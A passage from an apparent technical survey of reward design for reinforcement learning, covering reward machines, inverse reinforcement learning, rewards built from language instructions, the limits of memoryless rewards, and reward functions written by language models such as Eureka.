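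The machine can also supply a potential. In their 2020 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a tiny decision problem in which the agent can choose any event it likes. With γ = 0.9, "has coffee" is worth 1, because delivery is one event away, and "no coffee yet" is worth 0.9. The end states are worth 0. If these values v serve as the potential, every useful event earns 0 in total and everything else costs something. The published formula has a minus sign, Φ = −v, which the paper says encourages the agent to move towards completing the task. On the coffee machine it does something else:

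| Event | Total reward with Φ = v | Total reward with Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|
| Wanders without coffee | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Picks up coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Wanders with coffee | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Delivers coffee | 0 | 2 |
| Touches a plant before getting coffee | −0.9 | 0.9 |

With the minus sign, the agent gets a larger reward for delivery, but it also gets 0.9 for touching a plant and more for wandering than for picking up the coffee. The theorem guarantees that both versions have the same best policy, so the sign can affect only how long the agent takes to find it.

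### Detecting the events

The machine in the table takes only named events as input. A separate program, the labelling function, determines which of these events have happened at each step. In a grid world, this takes one line of code per event, because the agent reaches the coffee when it stands on a certain square. For a real robot, someone has to build a detector that recognises from camera images whether the gripper holds a cup, and another that detects when an elbow brushes a leaf. QRM's convergence proof applies to the reward that the machine outputs, so if the second detector misses the leaf, the robot can learn a policy that is optimal by that reward but knocks over the plants.

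In SPECTRL, a specification language that Kishor Jothimurugan, Rajeev Alur and Osbert Bastani published in 2019, each condition returns a number, such as the remaining distance to the coffee, instead of only true or false. The coffee task is written roughly as "(achieve coffee; achieve office) ensuring no plant". A compiler turns this into a machine much like the one above, with added registers that store numbers, such as the closest the robot has come to a plant. The program can then give partial credit to an attempt that fell short. However, the designer has to write a sensible measure of distance for every condition, which is some of the work that the specification was meant to save.

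Other researchers have written programs that learn the machine from experience. Suppose the agent starts with a one-state machine, then gets a reward of 0 for visiting the office without coffee and 1 for visiting with it. A single state cannot give two rewards for the same event, so the program looks for a larger machine that fits both visits, and two working states are enough. Zhe Xu and colleagues published a method in 2020 that infers the machine and the policy together. Toro Icarte and colleagues learned machines for agents that see only part of their world, where the machine's state can act as the agent's memory.

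These methods save the designer from writing the machine, but someone still has to supply the event detectors and the reward of 1 for a delivery. Detector errors are also harder to tolerate when the machine is unknown, a problem that *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses. If a detector occasionally reports coffee when there is none, some of the agent's records will show coffee, then the office, and no reward. A program that must fit every record exactly will add states to the machine to explain why these apparent deliveries earned no reward.

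## Inferring rewards from demonstrations and from instructions

Nearly all the methods described so far require somebody to state the goal formally, as a fitness function, a plan or a logical formula. Some goals are easier to demonstrate than to state this way. Drivers, for example, trade off delay against risk on every trip, even if they could not say how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find a reward function that would explain such behaviour. Other methods turn an instruction, such as "go to the green room", into a reward.

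### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use driving as an example and assume that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, R = w·φ. AutoRL used the same kind of template but looked for weights that produced a high fitness score. Here the weights have to make the demonstrated behaviour earn as much total reward as any alternative, or nearly as much, since people make mistakes.

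Suppose a person steers the parcel robot across a room by remote control. The first feature is 1 on every step, and the second is 1 on every step beside furniture. Leaving out discounting, the three possible routes earn these totals:

| Route | Steps | Steps beside furniture | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 4 | 6w₁ + 4w₂ |
| Middle | 8 | 1 | 8w₁ + w₂ |
| Wide | 12 | 0 | 12w₁ |

The person takes the middle route. If w₁ is −1, this route has a higher total reward than the direct one when w₂ is below −0.67, and a higher total reward than the wide one when w₂ is above −4. Any w₂ between −4 and −0.67 therefore fits the demonstration. So does any positive multiple of such a pair of weights, and so does setting both weights to 0, because all routes then tie.

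The choice between these rewards matters once the robot enters another room. Suppose a short route there takes 10 steps, two of them beside furniture, and a long route takes 14 steps, all in the open. With w₂ = −1, the short route has the higher total reward, −12 compared with −14. With w₂ = −3, its total falls to −16, so the long route is better.

Ng and Russell described the complete set of rewards that fit a given policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal if, for every state s and action a:

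Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

P is the probability of reaching s′ next, and V is the value of a state under π. The inequalities require that no single change of action leads to better states on average. Each is linear in the unknown rewards because V is a sum of discounted rewards. A reward of 0 everywhere satisfies them all.

Algorithms therefore need a tie-breaker. Maximum-margin methods pick the weights that put the demonstrated behaviour furthest ahead of the next-best alternative. With w₁ fixed at −1, this gives w₂ = −1.5, and the middle route scores 2.5 more than either of the others. The robot would then take the short route in the second room, although the person never showed a preference there. More demonstrations help if they differ. A demonstration of the long route in the second room would rule out every w₂ above −2.

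Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, point out another drawback of the early methods, which had to solve the whole reinforcement learning problem repeatedly as the weights changed. These methods used demonstrations instead of a fitness function, but they still ran reinforcement learning as an inner loop.

### Building the features as well

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) describes a program that builds the combined features a designer would otherwise have to supply for a weighted-sum reward. The program starts with a large collection of simple component features and uses "and" to join those relevant to the demonstrations. For example, it could join "moving fast" and "beside a wall" into one feature and give it a negative reward.

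The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds a reward for each state that makes the demonstrated actions optimal while staying close to what the current features can express. It then grows a decision tree over the component features to separate states with different rewards, and the paths through the tree become the new features. The algorithm outputs both the reward and the features. Because the features describe situations rather than particular places, Levine and colleagues could reuse them in new environments, including a stretch of simulated highway that was not in the training data.

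In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), the same researchers then used a Gaussian process, a type of model that also predicts fitness in some weight searches, to learn the reward as a nonlinear function of the features and estimate how relevant each feature was to the expert. In both methods, a person still chose the raw measurements, and combining them could not make up for a missing one.

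### A reward program with gaps

In Zhou and Li's method, a designer writes the structure of a reward program but leaves the numbers blank, and a computer fills them in from demonstrations. Unlike an evolved reward program, the result contains only events and conditions that the designer thought relevant.

In DoorKey, one of their test worlds, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. It sees at most a seven-by-seven area in front of it, and the standard reward pays only at the goal. This is their program in the form of a table:

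| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | gap 1 |
| Unlocks the door | gap 2 |
| Closes the door | gap 3, or 0 once the penalties for closing would exceed gap 2 |
| Picks up the key | gap 4 if the door is still locked, otherwise 0 |
| Drops the key | gap 5 if the door is still locked, otherwise 0 |

Suppose the five numbers are 1, 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.4. An agent that picks up the key, drops it, picks it up again, unlocks the door and walks to the goal earns 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.7. The agent loses 0.2 each of the first two times it closes the door and nothing after that, because a third penalty would bring the total to 0.6, more than the 0.5 it earns for unlocking the door. Zhou and Li added this rule so that an inexperienced agent would not learn to avoid the door altogether. The rule also puts gaps inside a condition, so the reward is no longer a weighted sum.

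The designer can also restrict the numbers. In DoorKey, gap 1 must be the largest and gap 2 the next largest, gap 3 must not be positive, and gaps 4 and 5 must add up to 0 or less. Without the last restriction, the agent might earn 0.3 for picking up the key and lose only 0.1 for dropping it, and could repeat the two forever. A further restriction is meant to keep the penalty for closing the door mild, but it appears in the paper as gap 2 + gap 3 ≤ 0, probably with the inequality reversed. As printed, it would make the penalty at least as large as the reward for unlocking, and the program's own rule would then cancel the penalty in all but a borderline case.

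To avoid training a new agent for every set of five numbers, Zhou and Li train one agent throughout and repeat four steps:

1. The agent acts in the world and learns from the program with the most likely numbers so far.
2. The computer samples several other sets of numbers and calculates the rewards each would have given for the behaviour it has just recorded.
3. A neural network learns to tell the expert's demonstrations from the behaviour that earns high rewards under the sampled programs.
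4. The computer shifts its probabilities towards numbers that make the network confuse the two, with a penalty for breaking the designer's restrictions.

This works by sampling because a program full of "if" conditions may have no usable gradient.

With ten demonstrations, agents learned DoorKey in fewer steps than with the standard reward. GAIL and GAN-GCL, which learn from demonstrations with neural networks alone, scored close to zero, though they had no hand-written program to help them. A single demonstration worked as well as ten in DoorKey and in KeyCorridor, where the agent searches several rooms for a key. In ObstructedMaze, where balls block the doors and boxes hide the keys, six demonstrations were enough, but performance dropped sharply with fewer. The finished programs could also be used to train new agents in larger worlds. For example, a program learned in a two-room maze worked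 in a nine-room maze.

Zhou and Li also tested how much the demonstrations contributed by filling the gaps with random numbers that obeyed the restrictions, using three sets per task. In DoorKey, all three sets still beat the standard reward, so the person's program and restrictions were useful even without demonstrations. In KeyCorridor, agents learned more slowly with the random numbers than with the standard reward, and in ObstructedMaze they tended to get worse as training went on. Demonstrations without the restrictions did only about as well as the standard reward in DoorKey.

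The harder tasks required much more work from the designer. The program for ObstructedMaze is about 40 lines long. When the agent unlocks a door, the program looks back through the agent's history and rewards the steps that made this possible, such as opening the box that held the key or moving the ball out of the way. Someone who can write this program has already done most of the reward design, and Zhou and Li say their next goal is to reduce that effort.

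### From a sentence to a reward

Many early systems for instructing robots translated a command directly into a series of actions, which often failed when the situation changed. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues instead translated the command into a reward function and left the robot to work out the actions (*Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, 2015).

Their training data paired commands with demonstrations of somebody carrying them out. An earlier report by MacGlashan and colleagues, *Translating English to Reward Functions* (2014), used commands from a user study. The possible rewards were logical statements about objects, such as "the block is in the green room". *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* describes these statements as both the reward function and the "machine language" for translation. MacGlashan and colleagues translated the commands with IBM Model 2, a statistical method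 from the early 1990s that learns which words in one language tend to go with which words in another.

Suppose a person demonstrates "take the block to the green room". Inverse reinforcement learning first finds the statement that best fits the route. If the task were only to enter the green room, pushing a block there would waste steps, so a statement about the block fits better. From many pairs of instructions and demonstrations, the program learns that "green" goes with the symbol for green. The ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning matters less here because the program chooses from a short list of statements rather than from all possible rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues report that the learned model worked in new environments and on a robot with different actions from those in training. *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* later replaced the demonstrations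 with feedback from a trainer.

Williams, Gopalan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, wanted to handle more complicated phrases, such as "the room that the block is in". They used a parser, a program that works out how the words of a sentence fit together, and had it combine the meanings of the words into a logical expression. "Go to the red chair" becomes roughly:

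near(the agent, the object that is red and a chair)

The robot gets a reward of 1 when the expression is true and 0 otherwise. The parts of an expression include nouns, adjectives, "the", size comparisons and four spatial relations (in, near, left of and right of). Phrases can nest, so these few parts can make many different rewards.

Williams and colleagues showed online workers pictures of a simulated world before and after a robot completed a task, and asked for a command that would produce the change. Each worker saw the same task in three layouts. The researchers removed 174 wrong or vague commands, leaving 2,037 that covered 23 tasks. The parser kept an expression only if it was false in the "before" picture and true in the "after" picture. Because this check needs no planning, learning from 50 training commands took 87 seconds, compared with 6.7 hours for a version that planned ten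 steps ahead to check every expression.

On commands it had not seen, the parser reached an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would mean it interpreted every command correctly. With the 174 bad commands left in, the score was 0.64. It fell to 0.71 when each command came with only one pair of pictures, because a robot that stops near a block in a blue room could have been told to go to the block or to the room.

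A correct interpretation could still produce the wrong behaviour. When Williams and colleagues told a real robot to get to the right of a block, they expected it to drive round. Instead, the robot moved the block, because the planner selected the more efficient way to make the expression true. The system also could not represent "walk carefully along the river", because its rewards described only where things end up. A formula in temporal logic or a reward machine could have expressed some such instructions, but somebody would still have had to define "carefully".

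Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite approach and rewarded the way an agent moved, not the result. They tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. They cut 2,708 three-second clips from 20 recordings of people playing, and online workers described the clips in 6,870 sentences such as "go left jumping once". They then trained a neural network called LEARN to judge whether a sentence matched a clip. For each clip, the network received only the share of time the player spent on each of 18 joystick actions, not the picture or the order of the actions.

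During play, the network compares the instruction with everything the agent has done so far. It outputs a probability p that the two match, and the agent receives a potential-based shaping reward with the potential:

Φ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the potential rises from 0 to 0.4, and with γ = 0.99 the agent gets about 0.4. The program multiplies this by a fixed weight and adds it to the task reward. A misunderstood instruction can slow learning but does not change the best policy.

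This system accepted any sentence, but could use it only to select a mixture of actions to encourage. "Left, then down" and "down, then left" should produce the same preference, and the system could not connect the word "skull" to anything on the screen. Goyal and colleagues found that this was still useful, probably because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction.

Goyal and colleagues tested 15 tasks, each with three descriptions, in rooms that supplied no training clips. Over 500,000 steps, agents with language rewards completed an average of 1,529 episodes, compared with 903 for agents with only a reward of 1 at the goal. They call this a 60% improvement, but their figures give 69%. The tasks varied widely in difficulty, so the averages mostly reflect the easy ones. Comparing the agents task by task gives better evidence. Those with language rewards learned significantly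 faster on 11 tasks, slower on one and about equally fast on three.

The one failure involved the word "jump". For "Jump once then down", the language reward had a correlation of only 0.07 with jumping, but 0.51 with moving left. Players usually jump while moving sideways, and the workers used the same word for jumping left, right and on the spot, so the network could not learn which action the word meant.

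### Words tied to one domain

None of the three systems could have handled the command "carry the cup to the kitchen without spilling". The first two had no symbol for spilling, and LEARN could only have turned the sentence into a preference for certain joystick moves. To add the command, researchers would have had to collect new pairs of sentences and behaviour and, for the logical systems, also write code that detects a spill.

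Even the most impressive generalisation depended on words that people had supplied. After training on six sentences about going to a green room and moving next to a block, Williams and colleagues' robot correctly followed "go to the blue room". But the researchers had put "blue" and its symbol in the parser's starting dictionary, so the parser only had to learn that colours could describe rooms.

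Two of the three versions of LEARN that Goyal and colleagues built used knowledge from outside the game. They began with representations of words or sentences that other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. Such representations can capture the similarity between "hop" and "jump", but they don't connect either word to a joystick action, so LEARN still had to learn that connection from the workers' descriptions. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended LEARN with BERT, a more capable language model, and used complete sequences of actions instead of totals. Agents learned better than with the original design, but the network still trained on recordings of play paired with instructions.

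## Which rewards the earlier methods could represent and which they could find

Suppose a robot never learns to carry a cup without spilling. The search space may contain no reward that penalises spills, so the method cannot represent what the designer wants. Or the space may contain one that the search never finds. A third possibility is that the designer had no way to state that spilling matters, for example because the fitness function counts only the cups that arrive.

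Earlier experiments failed in each of these ways. AutoRL's Humanoid template could not represent a bonus for an upright torso. Its search on Standup may have missed a reward that would have made the figure stand up and stay up. Krcah defined the goal of jumping as a height and got towers that never moved. Fixing one problem can worsen another, since a larger search space can represent more rewards but takes longer to search.

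| Form of reward | What it can represent | How the method finds it | How a person states the goal | Memory of the past | Readable | What else a person supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward table | Any reward on the listed conditions | Exhaustive search, if the table is small | Fitness function | Only if a condition records it | Yes, if small | Conditions, allowed values |
| Weighted features | Effects that add up | Up to about 1,000 training runs, or gradient ascent | Fitness function or demonstrations | Only if a feature records it | Yes, but easy to misread | Features |
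| Neural network | Almost any function of its inputs | Gradient ascent, given some early success | Fitness function | Yes, if the network has one | No | Inputs, network design |
| Evolved program | Any formula its parts can form | Mutation and crossover, mostly in small worlds | Fitness function | Only if an input or operator stores it | Sometimes | Inputs, operators, size limit |
| Potential | Guidance, but no new goal | Calculation, or learning from experience | Existing task reward | Only if the state records it | Often | Plan, simplified map or earlier tasks |
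| Reward machine | Any memoryless reward, plus stages and their order | No search if a person writes it | Logical formula or the machine itself | Limited to its states | Yes, if small | Event detectors, reward values |
| Program with gaps | Whatever its written structure allows | Sampling, for the numbers only | Demonstrations and restrictions | The whole episode | Yes | The program, event detectors |

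The limits of reward machines are known exactly. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a machine with one state can produce any reward that depends only on the current step. With more states, the reward can also depend on the past, as long as a finite set of patterns is enough to sort the possible histories. A reward machine cannot keep an unlimited count of visits, so *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) uses a more powerful language that can. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that an ordinary reward machine also cannot represent a reward that varies by chance, because it outputs fixed numbers.

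A program with gaps can represent any reward that a reward machine can, because it can store the machine's state in a variable. Zhou and Li give an example. Their programs can also read the whole episode, so a person can make the reward depend on the past in any way.

### Stacking two blocks gently

Suppose a robot arm must stack a red block on a blue one without jolting either. Researchers at DeepMind studied stacking and gentle handling separately.

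In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one toy brick on another within 7.5 seconds. With a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise, the arm made no progress, because random movements almost never produce a stack. With an extra 0.25 for lifting the brick and 0.125 for reaching it, the arm learned to lift but not to stack. It learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the gripper neared the brick and as the held brick neared its place.

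Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined gentleness as avoiding sudden increases in force. If a sensor in the robot's hand reads f newtons on one step and f′ on the next, the jolt is m = max(0, f′ − f). With their settings, the penalty for each sensor is:

m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

The curve in this formula makes the penalty depend on how quickly the force rises. Pressing with 4 newtons incurs a total penalty of 3.93 if the force rises in one step, but only 0.48 if it rises over four. If the penalty were simply m, the total would be 4 in both cases.

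Several forms of reward can combine stacking and gentleness. The versions below use invented numbers. In them, d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the red block, and p is the distance from the red block to its place on the blue block. "Lifted" and "stacked" are 1 when true and 0 otherwise.

A weighted sum might be:

R = −0.1d − 0.1p + 0.25 × lifted + stacked − 0.1m

The term for p applies even when the red block is on the table, so the arm can earn reward by pushing it towards the blue one. The term for m penalises a slow press as much as a sudden one. A designer who notices these problems can add a feature for each, but the search over weights cannot.

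Genetic programming could fix both problems by multiplying inputs:

R = stacked + lifted × (1 − p) − m × m

Closeness now counts only when the block is off the table, and a sudden press incurs a penalty of 16, while the gradual one incurs 4. But nothing in the reward guides the gripper to the block. The designer must also provide m as an input, because a formula that receives only the current force cannot calculate an increase in force. And if the fitness function counts stacks but not jolts, there is no selection pressure to keep the last term.

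A reward machine could treat the task as a series of stages:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lifted yet | hard jolt | failed | 0 |
| Not lifted yet | lifts the red block, no hard jolt | lifted | 0.25 |
| Lifted | hard jolt | failed | 0 |
| Lifted | red block rests on the blue one, gripper open, no hard jolt | stacked | 1 |
| Either | anything else | no change | 0 |

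The machine rewards lifting only once, so the arm cannot collect more reward by dropping the block and lifting it again. However, someone has to decide what counts as a hard jolt, and jolts below that limit carry no penalty. The machine also gives no guidance within a stage. Toro Icarte and colleagues' general version can provide that guidance, because each machine state can output a whole reward function, such as one that rises as p falls.

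A designer could instead write a program and leave the numbers to demonstrations:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Red block rests on the blue one, gripper open | gap 1 |
| Lifts the red block | gap 2 the first time, then 0 |
| m is greater than gap 3 | −gap 4 × number of such jolts so far |

If gap 4 is 0.1, the penalties for three hard jolts add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. A reward machine would need a separate state for each number of hard jolts. The demonstrations would show how gently a person handles the blocks, but not how much rougher the robot could be before it did any harm.

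All four versions depend on correct measurements. In one of Popov and colleagues' failed designs, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point. In another, the arm held the brick but never stacked it, because it would have lost the reward for holding before it earned the reward for stacking.

### Why a space of all computable functions is not enough

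Niekum chose PushGP partly because it can search the space of all computable functions. If a good reward for stacking blocks can be computed from the inputs, that space must contain it, but this does not help anyone find it.

The evolved stacking reward above has five operations and six places for an input or constant. With four operators and six inputs and constants to choose from, there are about 2 billion possible formulas of this size, though some are different ways of writing the same reward. With ten operations, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸. A traditional genetic programming run tests 51,000 formulas.

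Evolution builds on the formulas that score well, but it edits them without taking into account what the variables mean. *S-REINFORCE* (2023), which evolves descriptions of policies, uses a kind of mutation that changes a single operator or input. A mutation of this kind is as likely to change the last minus sign in the stacking reward to a plus as to make many other edits, even though the plus would reward the arm for jolting the blocks.

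Selection can make up for blind edits only if partly correct rewards score better than useless ones, and in stacking they may not. Popov and colleagues' reward for reaching and lifting was much closer to the final design than the sparse reward, but neither produced an arm that could stack, so a fitness function that counts stacks would give both zero. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues added only the penalty for jolts to the task reward, the robot learned to avoid touching anything. They had to add a curiosity reward for contacts whose penalty the robot could not yet predict. A search that found the right penalty before the curiosity reward would probably discard it.

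Gradient ascent on a neural network has the same weakness, since it also needs some success to start from.

### Why people still chose the variables

In all these methods a person chose the inputs to the reward function, so even the space of all computable functions contains only functions of those inputs. A network that takes the screen of an Atari game as input requires fewer such choices, but a person still chose the screen and the number of frames.

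A search cannot make this choice, because it cannot install a sensor. Popov and colleagues' program could read the positions of both bricks directly from the simulation, but they note that a real robot would need extra equipment to measure them. Measuring gentleness as Huang and colleagues define it requires force sensors.

Each added measurement enlarges the search space, so providing every available one is not a complete solution. The form of the information also matters. When Popov and colleagues stopped giving the arm its position relative to the bricks, it needed two to three times as much practice, even though that position could still be calculated from its joint angles and the bricks' positions. The test changed the agent's observations rather than its reward, but a search over formulas faces the same extra work if it must first build a useful quantity from raw measurements.

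### Tasks that no memoryless reward can express

Even with a perfect search and all the right sensors, some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov (memoryless) reward. Such a reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that these inexpressible tasks exist whether a task is described as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of possible histories.

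Imagine a delivery robot that passes obstacle A and then obstacle B. It can pass each one on the left or on the right, and its state records only which obstacle it is at. The designer wants it to be predictable, so "always left" and "always right" are both acceptable, but a mixture is not. Let a and a′ be the rewards for passing A on the left and right, and b and b′ the rewards for B:

| Policy | Acceptable | Return |
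|---|---|---|
| Left at both | yes | a + γb |
| Right at both | yes | a′ + γb′ |
| Left at A, right at B | no | a + γb′ |
| Right at A, left at B | no | a′ + γb |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + a′ + γ(b + b′), and so do the returns of the two mixtures. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both mixtures, their sum would also be higher, which is impossible.

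A reward with memory solves the problem. It can be 1 at B if the robot passes on the same side as it did at A, and 0 otherwise. A reward machine needs only a few states for this.

The designer could also settle for one side by giving a reward of 1 for every left pass, which makes "always left" the best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that any single policy that picks a fixed action in each state is optimal under some memoryless reward. They consider this too weak a test because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex world, so the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

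That requirement is much harder to meet. Skalse and Abate prove that a memoryless reward can rank policies by several goals only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of those goals. For example, a designer might want the arm to stack as many blocks as possible while keeping its average total of jolts below a limit. Except in trivial cases, no memoryless reward ranks all policies this way. Uchibe and Doya's Cyber Rodents avoided the problem because their learning algorithm handled constraints separately.

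Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. Under nearly all conditions, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers do not choose policies at random, so these results do not show how often the limit matters in practice.

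To check each set, the researchers used an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. A policy's return is the sum of each reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to collect it. The requirements on the returns are therefore linear in the unknown rewards, and a standard method called linear programming can solve them quickly. But the designer must first give the algorithm a full model of the world and a list of acceptable policies, and stating the task this way is much harder than finding the reward. Even four states and three actions allow 81 policies, and nobody could write such a list for a robot arm.

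### When a memoryless reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out which goals a memoryless reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles that produce different histories with known probabilities. The preferences must meet five conditions:

- Completeness: the designer prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.
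- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

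The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that each history can be given a number u, its utility, that describes how good it is. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility it causes, but that reward may depend on everything that happened before the step.

The fifth condition removes that dependence. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if utility can take this form:

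u(step, then history h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h)

Here r is a memoryless reward. The discount factor γ can differ from step to step, whereas most learning algorithms use one fixed value.

The delivery robot's task breaks the fifth condition. The designer prefers the robot to pass left at B if it passed left at A, and right at B if it passed right at A. Adding a step to the start has reversed the preference, but multiplying by a factor from 0 to 1 can only weaken or remove it. A strict limit on jolts can break independence and continuity instead, because mixing a forbidden option with a safe one may bring the average back under the limit.

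These results apply to any memoryless reward, whether a person, an evolutionary search or a language model wrote it. They also apply to rewards learned from images. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a reward model that scores camera images, so it can give the same reward to two situations that differ only in something the cameras do not capture. The paper notes that a memory or access to the whole episode could solve this. Without either, such a model could not reward the delivery robot correctly, because an image of the robot passing B does not show which side it took at A.

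## How rewards written by language models compare with the earlier methods

Unlike genetic programming, a language model can use the names of variables, because it has learned from huge amounts of text and code. Since 2023, researchers have replaced mutation with language models and kept most of the rest of the outer loop.

### Eureka and the earlier outer loop

Ma and colleagues took their definition of the problem from Singh, Lewis and Barto. A fitness function still scores the trained agents, and the program still trains an agent on every candidate that runs. The changes are in the search space, the way of proposing candidates and the feedback:

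| | Exhaustive search, 2009 | Genetic programming, 2010 | AutoRL, 2019 | Eureka, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search space | Four numbers in a table | Programs built from chosen inputs and operators | Weights in a fixed formula | Python code that uses any variable the environment exposes |
| Next candidates | Every allowed combination | Random edits to the fitter programs | Weights suggested by an optimiser | GPT-4's rewrites of the last round's best reward |
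| Feedback | Fitness | Fitness | Fitness | Fitness, and the value of each reward term during training |
| Candidates per search | 3,240 | 51,000 in a traditional run | Up to 1,000 | 80 |

Eureka sends GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, a short description of the task and the parts of the environment's code that define its states and actions, but no existing reward function. GPT-4 returns 16 reward functions. Some may crash, which PushGP's programs never do, but Eureka needs only one that runs. If each candidate independently had a 50% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash would be 1 in 65,536.

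Eureka trains an agent on each working candidate and picks the one with the highest fitness. It then sends GPT-4 that candidate with a "reward reflection", which lists the fitness and the value of each reward term at several points in training. A term whose value never changes, for example, is probably not helping the agent learn. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions, and the cycle runs for five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task, for a total of 400 candidates each.

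They print an example in which a robot hand must turn an object to a target orientation. Here e is the error in the orientation, d is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and ω is the speed at which the object turns:

| Term | First version | After several edits |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | exp(−20e) | 0.5 × exp(−30e) |
| Distance | d | 0.3 × exp(−10d) |
| Turning speed | no term | −0.2 × exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) if ω is above 0.5 |

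AutoRL could have made the change from 20 to 30. Genetic programming could have made the other changes too, but only by drawing the right parts at random. The edit to the distance term also corrected an error in the first version, which, as printed, gave more reward when the fingertips were further from the object.

The new term has its own error. It is labelled an "angular velocity penalty" in the code, but it subtracts 0.12 when ω is 0.6 and only about 0.001 when ω is 1.5, so it penalises slow turning and has almost no effect on fast spinning. The term is small, so the hand may learn the task anyway. As with the evolved PixelCopter program, people can read the reward and still misunderstand it, in this case because the label is misleading.

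### How good were Eureka's rewards?

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, nine from the Isaac Gym simulator and 20 that require two robot hands. They report that its rewards outperformed those written by experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

The 83% seems to include ties. According to the paper's results section, Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 24 of 29 (83%).

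A single task can also dominate an average of normalised scores. On the Isaac tasks, the score is the agent's gain over a sparse reward divided by the gain from the expert's reward, so if the expert's reward barely works, any success gets a very high score. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of score on six Isaac tasks and reported averages of 2.49 for its own system and 1.46 for Eureka. On one task, opening a cabinet with a robot arm, the expert's reward scored 0.123 and the system's scored 1, which gives a normalised score of 8.1. Without that task, the averages fall to 1.36 and 1.13.

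The comparison between Eureka and the experts has flaws that favor each side. The learning settings had been chosen to suit the experts' rewards, but Eureka could try 400 rewards per task and select the best by the same measure used in the final comparison. Ma and colleagues did retrain five new agents on each final reward, so the results are not simply those of the luckiest run.

In a further test, two rounds of 16 attempts worked better than 32 first attempts, so the revisions were useful. In another, removing the values of the separate terms from the reward reflection, which left only fitness values, lowered the average score on the Isaac tasks by 28.6%.

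Newer results give less support to both findings. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods on 21 robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and all but one of the methods had 40 candidates per search. The paper also tests 30 design choices. Only four clearly helped, including summarised feedback but not feedback on individual reward terms. Dividing a budget of 16 candidates in different ways, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one, made little difference on seven of ten tasks. On the other three, revision usually helped. A stronger model's first attempts may leave less to improve. Most of the generated rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights, which AutoRL did without a language model.

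### Free code and templates

Eureka's comparison with Language to Rewards, which Wenhao Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, indicates how much the freedom to write any code matters. In Language to Rewards, a language model first uses a template to turn an instruction into a description of the motion, then turns that description into code that sets the numbers in ready-made reward terms. As in AutoRL, people supply the terms, but the numbers come from the model's reading of the instruction.

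Ma and colleagues allowed Language to Rewards 16 candidates in each of five runs and, where possible, built its reward terms from the experts' own rewards. It performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, but much worse on robots with many joints. It even did worse than Eureka after its first round, when both systems had used the same number of candidates.

This result favours free-form code, since the templates already contained good reward terms. But Eureka's developers wrote those templates themselves, and they tested the template-based system without its usual planner, which works out movements directly from the reward. The original system also let a person type corrections between attempts.

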